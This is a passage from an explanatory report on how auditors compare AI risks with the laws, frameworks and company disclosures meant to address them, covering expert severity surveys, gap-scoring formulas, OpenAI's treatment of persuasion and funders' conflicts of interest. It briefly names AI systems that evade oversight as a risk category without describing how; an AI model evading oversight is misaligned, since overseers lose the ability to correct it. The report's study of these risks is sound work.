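| Does anyone require it, or have a strong reason to adopt it? | A law, a standard or an incentive |
| Do organizations carry it out? | Enforcement, money or staff |
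| Does it reduce the harm? | A better measure |

The gap for environmental harm is probably a lack of requirements, at least at the federal level in the United States. Five of the 13 documents propose a total of 11 measures against it, in a category that includes tracking energy use and offsetting emissions. Only two of Hung and colleagues' 684 federal documents cover the risk in detail. Engineers already know how to measure a data center's electricity use, so a lack of research is unlikely to be the problem.

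Power centralization is a less clear case. Some proposals in the taxonomy would plausibly help, such as plans to redistribute windfall profits and limits on any one investor's stake. But they belong to a subcategory on conflicts of interest with just eight mitigations from three documents, and nobody has tried most of them on a leading AI company. An auditor could record that a measure has been proposed for this risk, but should add that there is little reason yet for confidence that it would work.

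Technical methods for making models follow human intentions are almost as rare, with nine mitigations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier version of the taxonomy, highlights this low number because alignment matters so much for catastrophic risks. The 13 documents mainly cover how organizations should manage AI, though, and a search of research papers would find many more technical methods.

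Matching risks to measures can be worthless if the measures are vague. The Initiative warns that an organization could call almost anything it does to identify or reduce a risk "risk management." This subcategory and "testing and auditing" together contain 252 of the 831 mitigations, or 30%. Since either could apply to any risk, an auditor who accepted them everywhere would report no gaps in any of the 24 MIT subdomains. A safer rule is to count a test as a measure against fraud, for example, only if it could detect whether a model would help with fraud.

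The list also doesn't show whether anyone has adopted the measures. It includes ten mitigations from California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The researchers did not evaluate whether the measures work or what they cost.

Company reports show how hard it is to move from listing risks to acting on them. Of the 100 largest companies in Saeri and colleagues' study, 71 described a mitigation, but they seldom tied it to a risk. Only 68 acknowledged any AI risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging any.

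Existing reporting rules don't require companies to link risks to measures. Version 2 of the Hiroshima AI Process framework includes detailed questions about how companies manage AI, but none about which measure addresses which risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, comes closer because it requires companies to list every control in the standard and justify including or excluding each one. Adding a column to that list for the risk each control reduces would give auditors most of what they need.

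### The case for counting anyway

One strong piece of evidence for counting comes from climate policy. In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, Eskander and Fankhauser (2020) compared the number of climate laws in 133 countries with their emissions from 1999 to 2016. Each additional law was associated with a 0.78% fall in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output over its first three years, and a 1.79% fall after that. If the effects compound, a country with ten such laws would eventually emit about 17% less per unit of output than without them.

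Eskander and Fankhauser counted the laws without scoring their ambition or checking them for loopholes, and the count still predicted emissions. Many of the laws must have been weak, but the average one seems to have had some effect. A defender of AI gap analyses could reasonably argue that mentions of a risk are also informative in large numbers, even though each one is a crude measure.

The link between climate laws and lower emissions may not be entirely causal, because a country where voters have begun to care about the climate might pass more laws and also cut emissions for other reasons. The results also came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law. They may not hold for counts of bills, preambles and company statements, or for US federal AI policy, much of which has consisted of executive orders that the next president can revoke.

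A later study suggests that a few policies account for much of the reduction in emissions. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 large, sudden drops in emissions. Their method would miss small or gradual effects, and a single drop often followed several policies at once, so most of the 1,500 may still have helped a little. But an auditor who gave all 1,500 equal weight would learn very little about where the large cuts came from.

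Political scientists have tried to fix this by measuring "policy intensity." *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output* (Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert, 2015) scores each policy on six features and adds up the scores instead of counting policies. The right-hand column below adapts these features to AI.

| Feature | A question to ask of an AI law |
|---|---|
| Objectives | Does it set a target that someone could miss? |
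| Scope | How many of the relevant models, companies or uses does it cover? |
| Integration | Does it fit into a wider plan with other measures? |
| Budget | Is there money for the work? |
| Implementation | Who has to act, and what happens if they don't? |
| Monitoring | Does anyone check the results? |

Suppose four states each pass a law ordering a study of data center emissions, and each law scores 0.1 out of 1 for intensity. A fifth state passes a law that caps the emissions, funds inspectors and fines violators, and it scores 0.8. All five states count as having acted, but the fifth state's score is twice the other four combined.

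If an auditor averages the feature scores, a law with zero for implementation and full marks on everything else would get 0.83, even if nobody was obliged to follow it. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because a zero on any feature makes the overall score zero, but it may be too harsh on a law that only lacks its own budget.

Hung and colleagues combined breadth and depth for sectors of the economy in a way that gives bare mentions some credit, but much less than breadth alone would. They multiply the share of documents on a risk that mention a sector by a depth score of at least 0.1, then take the square root. If 64% of the documents mention a sector and none gives details, the result is the square root of 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.25. With a minimum depth score of 0.05, which they also tested, it would be 0.18. Adding depth widened the gap between vulnerability and coverage for the information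 sector and for national security, both of which had looked well covered by breadth alone.

### What would have to be true for AI

Eskander and Fankhauser found that a higher number of climate laws predicts lower emissions, using emissions figures for every country and year. No comparable data exist for manipulation by chatbots or for AI systems that evade oversight, and none can exist for catastrophes that have never happened. To test whether a higher number of AI laws predicts less harm, researchers would have to use an earlier sign of trouble, such as how often models help with dangerous requests in standard tests, and then show that it is related to the harm.

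They would also need places with different laws. These could be American states, since some have passed many AI laws and others few. But a country's emissions come from its own power plants and cars, whereas most of the AI that people use in Ohio comes from companies in California. If California's law makes a model safer, people in Ohio benefit too, so comparing the two states would show no effect even though the law worked.

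The best harm to try this on is probably one where the person responsible is often local, such as sexual deepfakes of classmates or former partners. States have passed laws against these deepfakes at different times, so researchers could compare the change in the number of victims after each law with the change in states that had not yet passed one. They would need to survey people in every state, starting before the laws took effect. They couldn't rely on police reports, because a new law gives victims a reason to come forward and could make the problem appear to grow.

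## Telling neglect from justified low priority

An institution can have good reasons not to address a risk. A regulator can't work on every risk at once, and a company gains little by planning for harms its products can't cause. An auditor who finds an empty cell in a coverage matrix therefore has to rule out such reasons before calling it neglect.

### Innocent reasons for an empty cell

| Possible reason | How to test it |
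|---|---|
| Another body handles the risk | Ask that body, and look for something it has recently done about the risk |
| General law covers it | Write a specific case of the harm and have a lawyer check who could act |
| The risk is minor | Get an estimate of the expected harm from people who didn't build the catalog |
| Nothing useful can be done yet | Ask several specialists which project they would start now and how they would judge its success |
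| The work is secret | Ask someone with access, such as a legislative committee or an auditor bound by confidentiality |

The first test needs answers from both bodies, because each may believe that the other is responsible. If a financial regulator says that voice-cloning fraud is a matter for the police, the auditor should also ask the police.

The same risk can be more serious in some sectors than in others. Hung and colleagues suggest that federal documents rarely mention hotels, restaurants and similar services partly because these businesses have been slow to adopt AI. Experts also rated that sector's vulnerability as fairly low, so the small number of mentions looks reasonable for now. The auditor should date that judgment, since it could stop being true as adoption spreads.

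If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, an agency has a fair excuse for not writing detailed rules about it, but a much weaker one for funding no research, because research is how people find out what works. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a catastrophic risk with no good mitigation might still call for restricting deployment, pausing development or helping society adapt.

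Secrecy explains some gaps better than others. Hung and colleagues note that their corpus may lack classified national security documents. Adding these would mostly raise the count for a sector that already has the most mentions, so their absence probably doesn't explain the gap in finance.

Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for companies, but few have anywhere to report AI risks in confidence. According to Saeri and colleagues, the main exceptions are developers of the most capable models, which must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and to a California agency. Those bodies could publish how many reports they receive on each risk without naming any company, which would show auditors where activity is hidden because it is reported in confidence.

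An institution that deliberately set a risk aside can usually show when it made that decision and why. If it can show neither, the auditor has some evidence that nobody considered the risk.

### How the Delphi study measured need

The federal study and the company study rely on the same survey of 272 experts from 37 countries to judge whether a risk is minor. Saeri and colleagues ran the survey in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, experts could revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

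For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no measures specific to AI.
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors and seven kinds of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for addressing it. Each expert then chose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns.

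Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
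| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. The count of 18 is also uncertain, because the interval for false information extends below 10%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

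More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. So some of the 18 risks may have passed 10% mainly because experts could imagine a very expensive accident.

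A reader also cannot combine the 18 probabilities into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks overlap and the experts did not estimate the combined chance. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

### Who the experts were and how far they agreed

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. About 79% of the experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities. Only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

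The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' referrals, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with accurate track records do.

A different group rated each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, and each group consisted of people who had chosen to work on that risk. If specialists in one field are more pessimistic than those in another, their risk will rank as more severe.

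The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Both also appear in the severity table, which makes their high ranking more credible. Overreliance on AI came eighth among top concerns but 20th by severity, so an auditor who would see a large gap in its coverage using the top-concerns ranking might see none using the severity ranking.

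Saeri and colleagues tested the vulnerability and responsibility ratings for consensus. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) When the median rating for an actor was "extremely vulnerable", the experts reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% for "moderately vulnerable". Some of this agreement may be due to the method, because the experts saw the group's results and their own earlier answers were already filled in.

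The researchers set no such test for severity, and experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. A mean of 12% could come from a panel where everyone answered 12%, or from one where a fifth answered 60% and the rest answered zero. An auditor would want to know which, because members of the second panel disagree about whether the danger exists.

### One taxonomy for coverage and need

The Delphi study uses the same 24 MIT categories as the federal and company studies, so an auditor can compare need with coverage category by category, without mapping one taxonomy onto another. But a risk that the taxonomy leaves out has no score for either need or coverage.

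Overlapping categories can also distort both severity ratings and coverage counts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Experts could count that danger twice when rating severity, while a coder might record a law against it only once.

AI welfare has no usable standard of need. The survey's severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so experts were told to adapt the one for human rights, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. An auditor can report that no federal document mentions AI welfare, but can't use this survey to decide whether any should.

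The core Delphi team also overlaps with the teams behind both coverage studies, so a panel recruited by other researchers and using another catalog would be a useful check.

### Whether companies acknowledge the most severe risks

In the company study, Saeri and colleagues compared the severity of 23 risks with the share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge each one. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28. The correlation was similar, at −0.26, in the scenario with pragmatic mitigations.

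The interval is wide because there are only 23 risks. It rules out a strong tendency for companies to acknowledge the most severe risks more often, but not a weak tendency in that direction or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

Even a correlation of zero wouldn't show that companies are neglecting their duties. The experts rated harm to the world, but a company might reasonably focus on the risks in its own business. A supermarket chain, for example, has little reason to discuss an AI race between countries.

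Companies did pay more attention to risks that threaten their own sector. Each additional point on the five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4-percentage-point increase in the share of companies acknowledging the risk. The information sector may explain some of this association, since experts consider it highly vulnerable and its companies acknowledge the most risks. But when experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies in that sector failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time. This is better evidence of a gap than the missing correlation, because those companies are exposed to the risks in question.

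### Divergence scores in the federal study

Hung and colleagues turned the experts' vulnerability ratings into a gap score for each pair of a sector and a risk. They called it attention divergence:

normalized vulnerability = (rating − 1) ÷ 4

sector share = (documents that mention both the risk and the sector) ÷ (documents that mention the risk)

attention divergence = normalized vulnerability − sector share

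For finance and fraud, the experts' median rating was 5, which rescales to (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. The reported sector share is 0.20, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The 0.20 is uncertain because the study may have mixed up fraud and cyberattacks, but it is good enough to illustrate the method.

A second version includes depth, the share of documents on both the risk and the sector that treat the pair in detail:

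adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

integrated divergence = normalized vulnerability − √(sector share × adjusted depth)

If the depth for finance and fraud is 0.4, the adjusted depth is 0.46 and the coverage term is √(0.20 × 0.46), or about 0.30. The integrated divergence is therefore about 0.70.

Accounting for depth has made the gap smaller, even though 60% of the documents on both fraud and finance give no detail. The gap shrinks whenever the adjusted depth is larger than the sector share, which in this example means any depth above about 11%. For a sector with few mentions, the depth-adjusted score is often more lenient than the unadjusted one.

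Both versions subtract quantities that have no common scale. A rating of 5 means "extremely vulnerable", which doesn't imply that every document on fraud should mention finance. But attention divergence reaches zero only if they all do. A sector rated 3 would need to appear in half the documents for its divergence to be zero.

If all 14 sectors had a rating of 3, the average document on each risk would have to mention seven sectors for every gap to close. In the published counts, the average federal document mentions about four. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that most of the gaps are positive by construction.

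Comparing ranks, without the subtraction, still suggests a mismatch for finance. Experts place it among the three most vulnerable sectors, but it ranks only tenth of 14 by number of federal documents.

Another problem arises when Hung and colleagues combine the scores for the 24 risks into one figure for each sector. They square the gaps, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring removes the minus sign, so coverage beyond what a sector's rating warrants is penalized as much as an equal shortfall. The table shows three invented sectors with two risks each.

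| Sector | Gap on first risk | Gap on second risk | Combined score | Combined score if negative gaps count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little coverage of both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Too little of one, too much of the other | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Too much coverage of both | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |

This probably makes little difference for finance, which has high ratings and low shares on most risks. It matters more for public administration, which has lower ratings and appears in more than half the documents in every risk domain, so part of its score may come from extra attention. Counting negative gaps as zero, as in the last column, would fix this.

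Finance still has the largest attention divergence when Hung and colleagues leave out AI welfare and its unreliable ratings.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A large gap between need and coverage still doesn't tell a funder where another dollar would do the most good. The effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they help most, often compares problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The careers charity 80,000 Hours defines the three so that they multiply:

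good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- **Importance** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

The same formula works for staff. Suppose two risks each cause 10,000 units of harm. One hundred people work on the first, and adding one more, a 1% increase, would reduce the harm by 0.1%, or 10 units. Only ten people work on the second, but it is harder to reduce, and a 1% increase in staff would lower the harm by 0.005%. One more person is a 10% increase, which would prevent 5 units of harm. The new person should therefore work on the first risk, even though the second is ten times as neglected.

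Critics accept the arithmetic but doubt that it helps. In a 2019 post, *The ITN framework, cost-effectiveness, and cause prioritisation*, John Halstead argued that anyone who knew all three factors could simply calculate the cost-effectiveness of more work. People who don't know them tend to judge each factor loosely and can easily count the same consideration twice. For example, a problem may seem intractable because few people have tried to solve it.

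Another objection is that neglected problems don't always offer the best returns. The first inspector at a new agency may achieve little until the agency also has lawyers and a testing laboratory. In that case, the tenth hire accomplishes more than the first, and a funder with a small budget might do better to join an established effort.

The framework does show what coverage audits lack. The Delphi study estimates importance, but it didn't assess which mitigations would work or how easy each risk would be to reduce. Experts expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. That might suggest the risk is tractable, but Saeri and colleagues warn that it might only reflect a high starting point, with more room to fall.

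Neglectedness is missing too, because the formula calls for money or staff, whereas an audit counts documents.

### What medical research funders learned

Medicine has better data on need and spending than AI risk does, but researchers still found it hard to say which diseases were neglected. In *The Relation between Funding by the National Institutes of Health and the Burden of Disease* (1999), Gross, Anderson and Powe compared NIH spending on 29 diseases with six measures of the harm each disease causes in the United States.

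The answer depended on the measure. Funding had no significant relationship with new cases, existing cases or days spent in hospital. It was weakly correlated with deaths (0.40) and years of life lost (0.42), and most strongly correlated with disability-adjusted life-years (0.62), which combine early death with time spent ill. Critics could have cited case counts to accuse the agency of ignoring need, and its defenders could have cited disability-adjusted life-years in response.

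By that last measure, AIDS and breast cancer received more research funding than their burden predicted, and peptic ulcers were among the diseases that received less. Researchers had discovered in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers, and by 1994 the agency's expert panel was recommending antibiotics. Much of the remaining burden came from patients who weren't getting a known cure, so low research spending on ulcers may have been sensible even though the disease still did a lot of harm.

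AI risks could follow the same pattern. If developers already know how to prevent a harm but don't bother, a funder who sees few research papers on it should pay for enforcement instead of more research.

People who map gaps in medical evidence also record why each gap exists. Robinson, Saldanha and McKoy proposed four reasons in 2011: too little information, biased information, inconsistent results, or studies that measured the wrong thing. Each calls for a different response. More studies would help where there is too little information, but repeating a flawed design would waste money. An AI coverage matrix could include a column for the reason behind each empty cell.

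Who defines need also matters. Crowe and colleagues (2015) looked at research priorities that British patients and clinicians had set together. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments in those priorities, but 86% of the treatments in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians more often asked about physical therapy, psychological support and similar care.

The Delphi panel has a comparable limit. Its experts judged AI users and the public to be the groups most vulnerable to AI risks, but the study recruited them for their expertise, not to represent those groups. A panel of teachers, call center workers or parents might rank the risks differently.

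### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Companies seldom explain why they leave a risk out, but OpenAI did in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The original version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, persuasion was the only one of these four risks it rated above "low".

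OpenAI gave two of the innocent reasons. It said other processes would handle the risk, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also said persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as an exploratory category. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.

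OpenAI's first reason only partly holds up, because the other processes exist but take effect only after release. Under the old framework, OpenAI measured a model's persuasiveness before releasing it and had levels that called for stronger safeguards. A ban on political campaigning applies to customers using a released model, and investigators can detect an influence campaign only once it has started.

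thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that persuasion isn't even one of the framework's research categories. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe offered a more neutral reading to Fortune (2025). He suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics is still contested.

The second reason depends on the definition of severe harm. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A manipulated election might do neither. The Delphi study's scale also covers damage to democracy, so the same event could rank much higher on it. OpenAI and the study's experts could therefore agree on what a persuasive model might do and still disagree about whether persuasion belongs in the framework.

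The Delphi results can't show whether persuasion is neglected or justifiably a low priority, because MIT's taxonomy has no separate category for persuasion and splits it among dangerous capabilities, disinformation and fraud. Experts rated dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, but that category also includes hacking and weapons development.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 does cover manipulation. The Preparedness Framework may also change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company had begun a new version, but the two events that prompted it involved hacking rather than persuasion. OpenAI was still judging a new model by the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, which linked to the 2025 update.

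An auditor should therefore record persuasion as moved, not dropped, and then compare the new coverage with the old. The auditor should check whether OpenAI still tests models for persuasiveness before release, and what result would require the company to act.

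## Who commissions gap analyses and how their aims shape the results

Many decisions in a gap analysis are partly matters of judgment, such as whether OpenAI moved persuasion to another policy or dropped it. Some of the analysts' employers and donors may prefer one answer to another. A few sponsors say openly that they want change. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies with the stated aim of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards."

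| Type of sponsor | Audit | Money or employers behind it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| University and its donors | The 200-company study by Saeri and colleagues | Commonwealth Bank of Australia | Provide a baseline for disclosure rules |
| Official auditor | GAO's review of AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure | US Congress | Check whether agencies had assessed the risks properly |
| Campaign group | The AI Safety Index | The institute's donors | Put pressure on AI companies |
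| Company | Bench-2-CoP, by Prandi and colleagues | DEXAI and two Italian universities | Test whether benchmarks can show compliance with EU rules |
| Individual | *Most AI governance doesn't govern* | One author | See whether laws and policies act on the risks they name |

### Funding and declared interests

Commonwealth Bank of Australia helped fund both the company study, which measures coverage, and the Delphi study, which provides the accompanying standard of need. In the Delphi paper, Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the study's design but did not influence how they gathered, analyzed, interpreted or reported the data. The company study includes the same statement.

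It is hard to say which result a bank would want. The bank might like regulators to take AI-enabled fraud more seriously, but the Delphi experts also rated finance among the most vulnerable sectors, which could lead to more regulation of banks. The bank is not one of the 200 companies, although its competitor National Australia Bank is.

A more direct conflict is that some of the research group's other funders are among the companies it studied. Saeri and colleagues disclose that these organizations fund MIT FutureTech or its AI Risk Initiative, state that none of them influenced the research, and declare no competing interests. But the funding statement doesn't name them, so readers can't check whether they got more generous scores than similar companies. The person who chose the final documents looked at all of a company's records together, so that step was not blind to the company's identity.

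The MIT repository had a different funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Slattery and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design, collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Open Philanthropy also recommended about $13.3 million over four years for research led by Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech and coauthored the repository and both studies. A later grant, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology AI Trends and Impacts Research* (2025), added $3.6 million. Both grants were for modeling the trends and impacts of AI and computing, and neither grant's entry mentions the repository.

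Several audits of laws use AGORA, an archive that belongs to Georgetown's CSET. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its founding grant of $55 million in 2019, five years before AGORA launched. That grant was for the whole center and doesn't show who funds AGORA today. Still, Open Philanthropy has supported both the group that wrote the most widely used risk catalog and the center that maintains AGORA, the most widely used corpus.

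Two of the repository's ten authors, James Dao and Soroush Pour, work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks. The paper declares this as a potential conflict of interest and states that it did not influence the design, classifications or conclusions. A third author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, an affiliation listed under the paper's title but not in its declaration of interests.

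Reuel and colleagues disclose that some members of their research coalition, including coauthors, contributed to models or reported evaluations that the study analyzed. They say they selected and scored every item by the same procedure, whoever had worked on it. Several coauthors work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which have both released AI models.

Bench-2-CoP has six authors, four of whom list an affiliation with DEXAI, a small Italian company that works on AI ethics. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with the EU's rules. A company that sells compliance advice or testing could benefit from that conclusion, so readers need to know what DEXAI sells.

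Vendors can also have an interest in a catalog they don't maintain. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us*, Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built its framework of more than 100 controls partly on the MIT repository. Credo AI's head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, also coauthored the Delphi study, and many of the study's coauthors served as experts in it. Saeri and colleagues disclose that some panelists may work for organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI. One person has little effect on a panel of 272, but the smallest group that rated a risk had only 34 people, so each supplied about 3% of its answers.

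The Future of Life Institute depends on donations. Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin gave the largest, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, in 2021. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI is now one of the nine companies the index grades. The institute also organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A reader who knows this can guess what the institute wants companies to do, but it is harder to guess what a bank or a university wants.

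### Where an aim can enter

Reuel and colleagues took their catalog of seven social impacts from a 2023 taxonomy by Irene Solaiman and others, and Solaiman is also a coauthor of the audit. They rejected other taxonomies as too detailed to apply, too general, or limited to how models behave. Those reasons are sensible, and people who wrote a taxonomy will probably apply it consistently, but they are less likely than outsiders to notice what it leaves out.

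GAO, an official auditor, could use its checklist to fault an agency for skipping a step in its risk assessment, but it had no independent list of AI risks to help it find dangers that every agency had missed.

CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* announces that teams from Purdue, Carnegie Mellon and MIT's AI Risk Initiative will help find, screen and annotate documents for the AGORA archive. More staff should make the archive more complete, but the AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the risk catalog, will now also help decide which documents auditors compare with that catalog.

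The purpose of an audit can also determine which companies it covers. METR set out to find common elements in published safety frameworks, so its comparison leaves out companies without one. The AI Safety Index covers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, none of which is in METR's table. A group campaigning for companies to publish frameworks has good reason to include those that haven't.

The threshold for counting a risk as "covered" can change the conclusion of a gap analysis. In Jaworski and Sutton's study, the share of UK annual reports that mentioned AI as a risk was nearly ten times the share with substantive disclosure. Using the same scores, a business association could quote the first figure to argue that voluntary reporting works, and a campaigner could quote the second to argue that it doesn't.

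Saeri and colleagues originally planned for their Delphi study to count any financial loss above $10 billion as catastrophic. During pilot testing, they raised the minimum to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The higher threshold probably led experts to give lower chances of catastrophe. It also left some losses unclassified, such as a $50 billion loss, which is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic."

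In the company study, Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, such as AI-enabled cyber threats. Banks and insurers would also report on fraud, and companies that deploy AI would report on multi-agent risks. The proposal follows reasonably from their findings, but it would also make their own work more important, since they suggest using the Delphi ratings to decide which risks each company reports on.

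*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for more independent audits of AI developers and more funding for them. Its coauthors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and at UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. These coauthors know the subject well, and some of their employers could get more work if governments took the paper's advice.

### Two ratings of AI developers

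The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rating led by Stanford researchers, shows how much the purpose can matter. It measures how openly developers report on their models. Reuel and colleagues describe the 2024 version.

| | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How responsibly do companies handle safety? | What do developers disclose? |
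| Covers | 9 companies | 14 models |
| Indicators | 37, in six areas | 100, across the whole supply chain |
| Treatment of risk | Includes a separate area for existential safety | Checks whether developers report broad types of risk evaluation |

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers assigned the grades for the safety index, and existential safety was the weakest area across the industry. The transparency index has no existential safety area, so it could not have produced that finding. It showed that developers report unevenly.

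The same action can even raise a developer's score in one index and lower it in the other. If a company publishes a test showing that its model readily helps people carry out cyberattacks, it should do well on an indicator about reporting risk evaluations. But a reviewer grading safety might mark the company down for the result.

The Future of Life Institute calls its index impartial. A group that wants higher standards can still grade fairly, and using outside reviewers helps. But the institute chose what to grade, and the reviewers have to decide how good a plan for controlling future AI systems should be when nobody knows what would work. Every company may do badly if reviewers expect a convincing plan, but some may do well if reviewers give credit for a serious research program.

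The evidence is also uneven. The reviewers relied mainly on public material, plus a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply and missed a chance to describe unpublished work. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July.

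### Reasons to doubt that sponsors change the results

None of this shows that a sponsor changed a finding, and some findings are awkward for the people who funded or wrote the studies. A bank-supported study found that most companies in "extremely vulnerable" sectors, which often include finance, don't acknowledge the risks it examined. Reuel and colleagues criticize developers' reporting even though some coauthors had worked on the models.

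Outsiders can also check much of the work, so a biased coder would run a real risk of being caught. Saeri and colleagues have published the data from both of their studies, Slattery and colleagues the repository's data, and Reuel and colleagues their scores. The passages behind the scores in *Most AI governance doesn't govern* are also public.

Open data lets readers rescore individual cells, but it is less useful against bias in the design, such as leaving out relevant documents or giving a risk no row. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and device studies gives some reason for concern. It found that studies funded by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favorable results, and the usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The effect may well be smaller for AI audits, because a drug company has a much clearer interest in the outcome than most sponsors of gap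 analyses do.

Existing AI audits can't show whether a sponsor's aims shape the results, because the audits also differ in catalog, corpus and rubric. A direct test would be to give the same question and budget to two teams, one working for an industry group and the other for a campaign group. Each team would choose its own catalog and documents, then score both sets of documents. If the teams gave the same documents similar scores but reported different gaps, the difference would come from how they designed their analyses.

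### What an audit should disclose

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies have to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Most gap analyses use public documents and don't need rules that strict, but readers should be able to find five things:

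1. **Funding.** The audit should name everyone who paid for it, the main funders of the group that did the work, and any funder that the audit also examines. It should also say what the authors' employers sell.
2. **Rules for choosing documents.** Auditors should write these before they start coding and publish a list of what they left out, with reasons. Saeri and colleagues explain why they excluded model cards, for example, so another team could add the cards and see whether the results for AI developers change.
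3. **The rubric.** This includes examples of borderline cases, the full prompt if a language model did the coding, and any changes the auditors made after seeing results.
4. **The score in every cell.** Each score needs the passage that supports it and a note of whether a person or a model assigned it. Totals alone don't let anyone find a mistake.
5. **Results under a second catalog.** Someone with different aims should have written it. The auditor should separate gaps that disappear from gaps that the second catalog can't test. If the federal study used IBM's catalog, for instance, it could not confirm or refute the gap in power centralization, because that catalog has no entry for the concentration of power.
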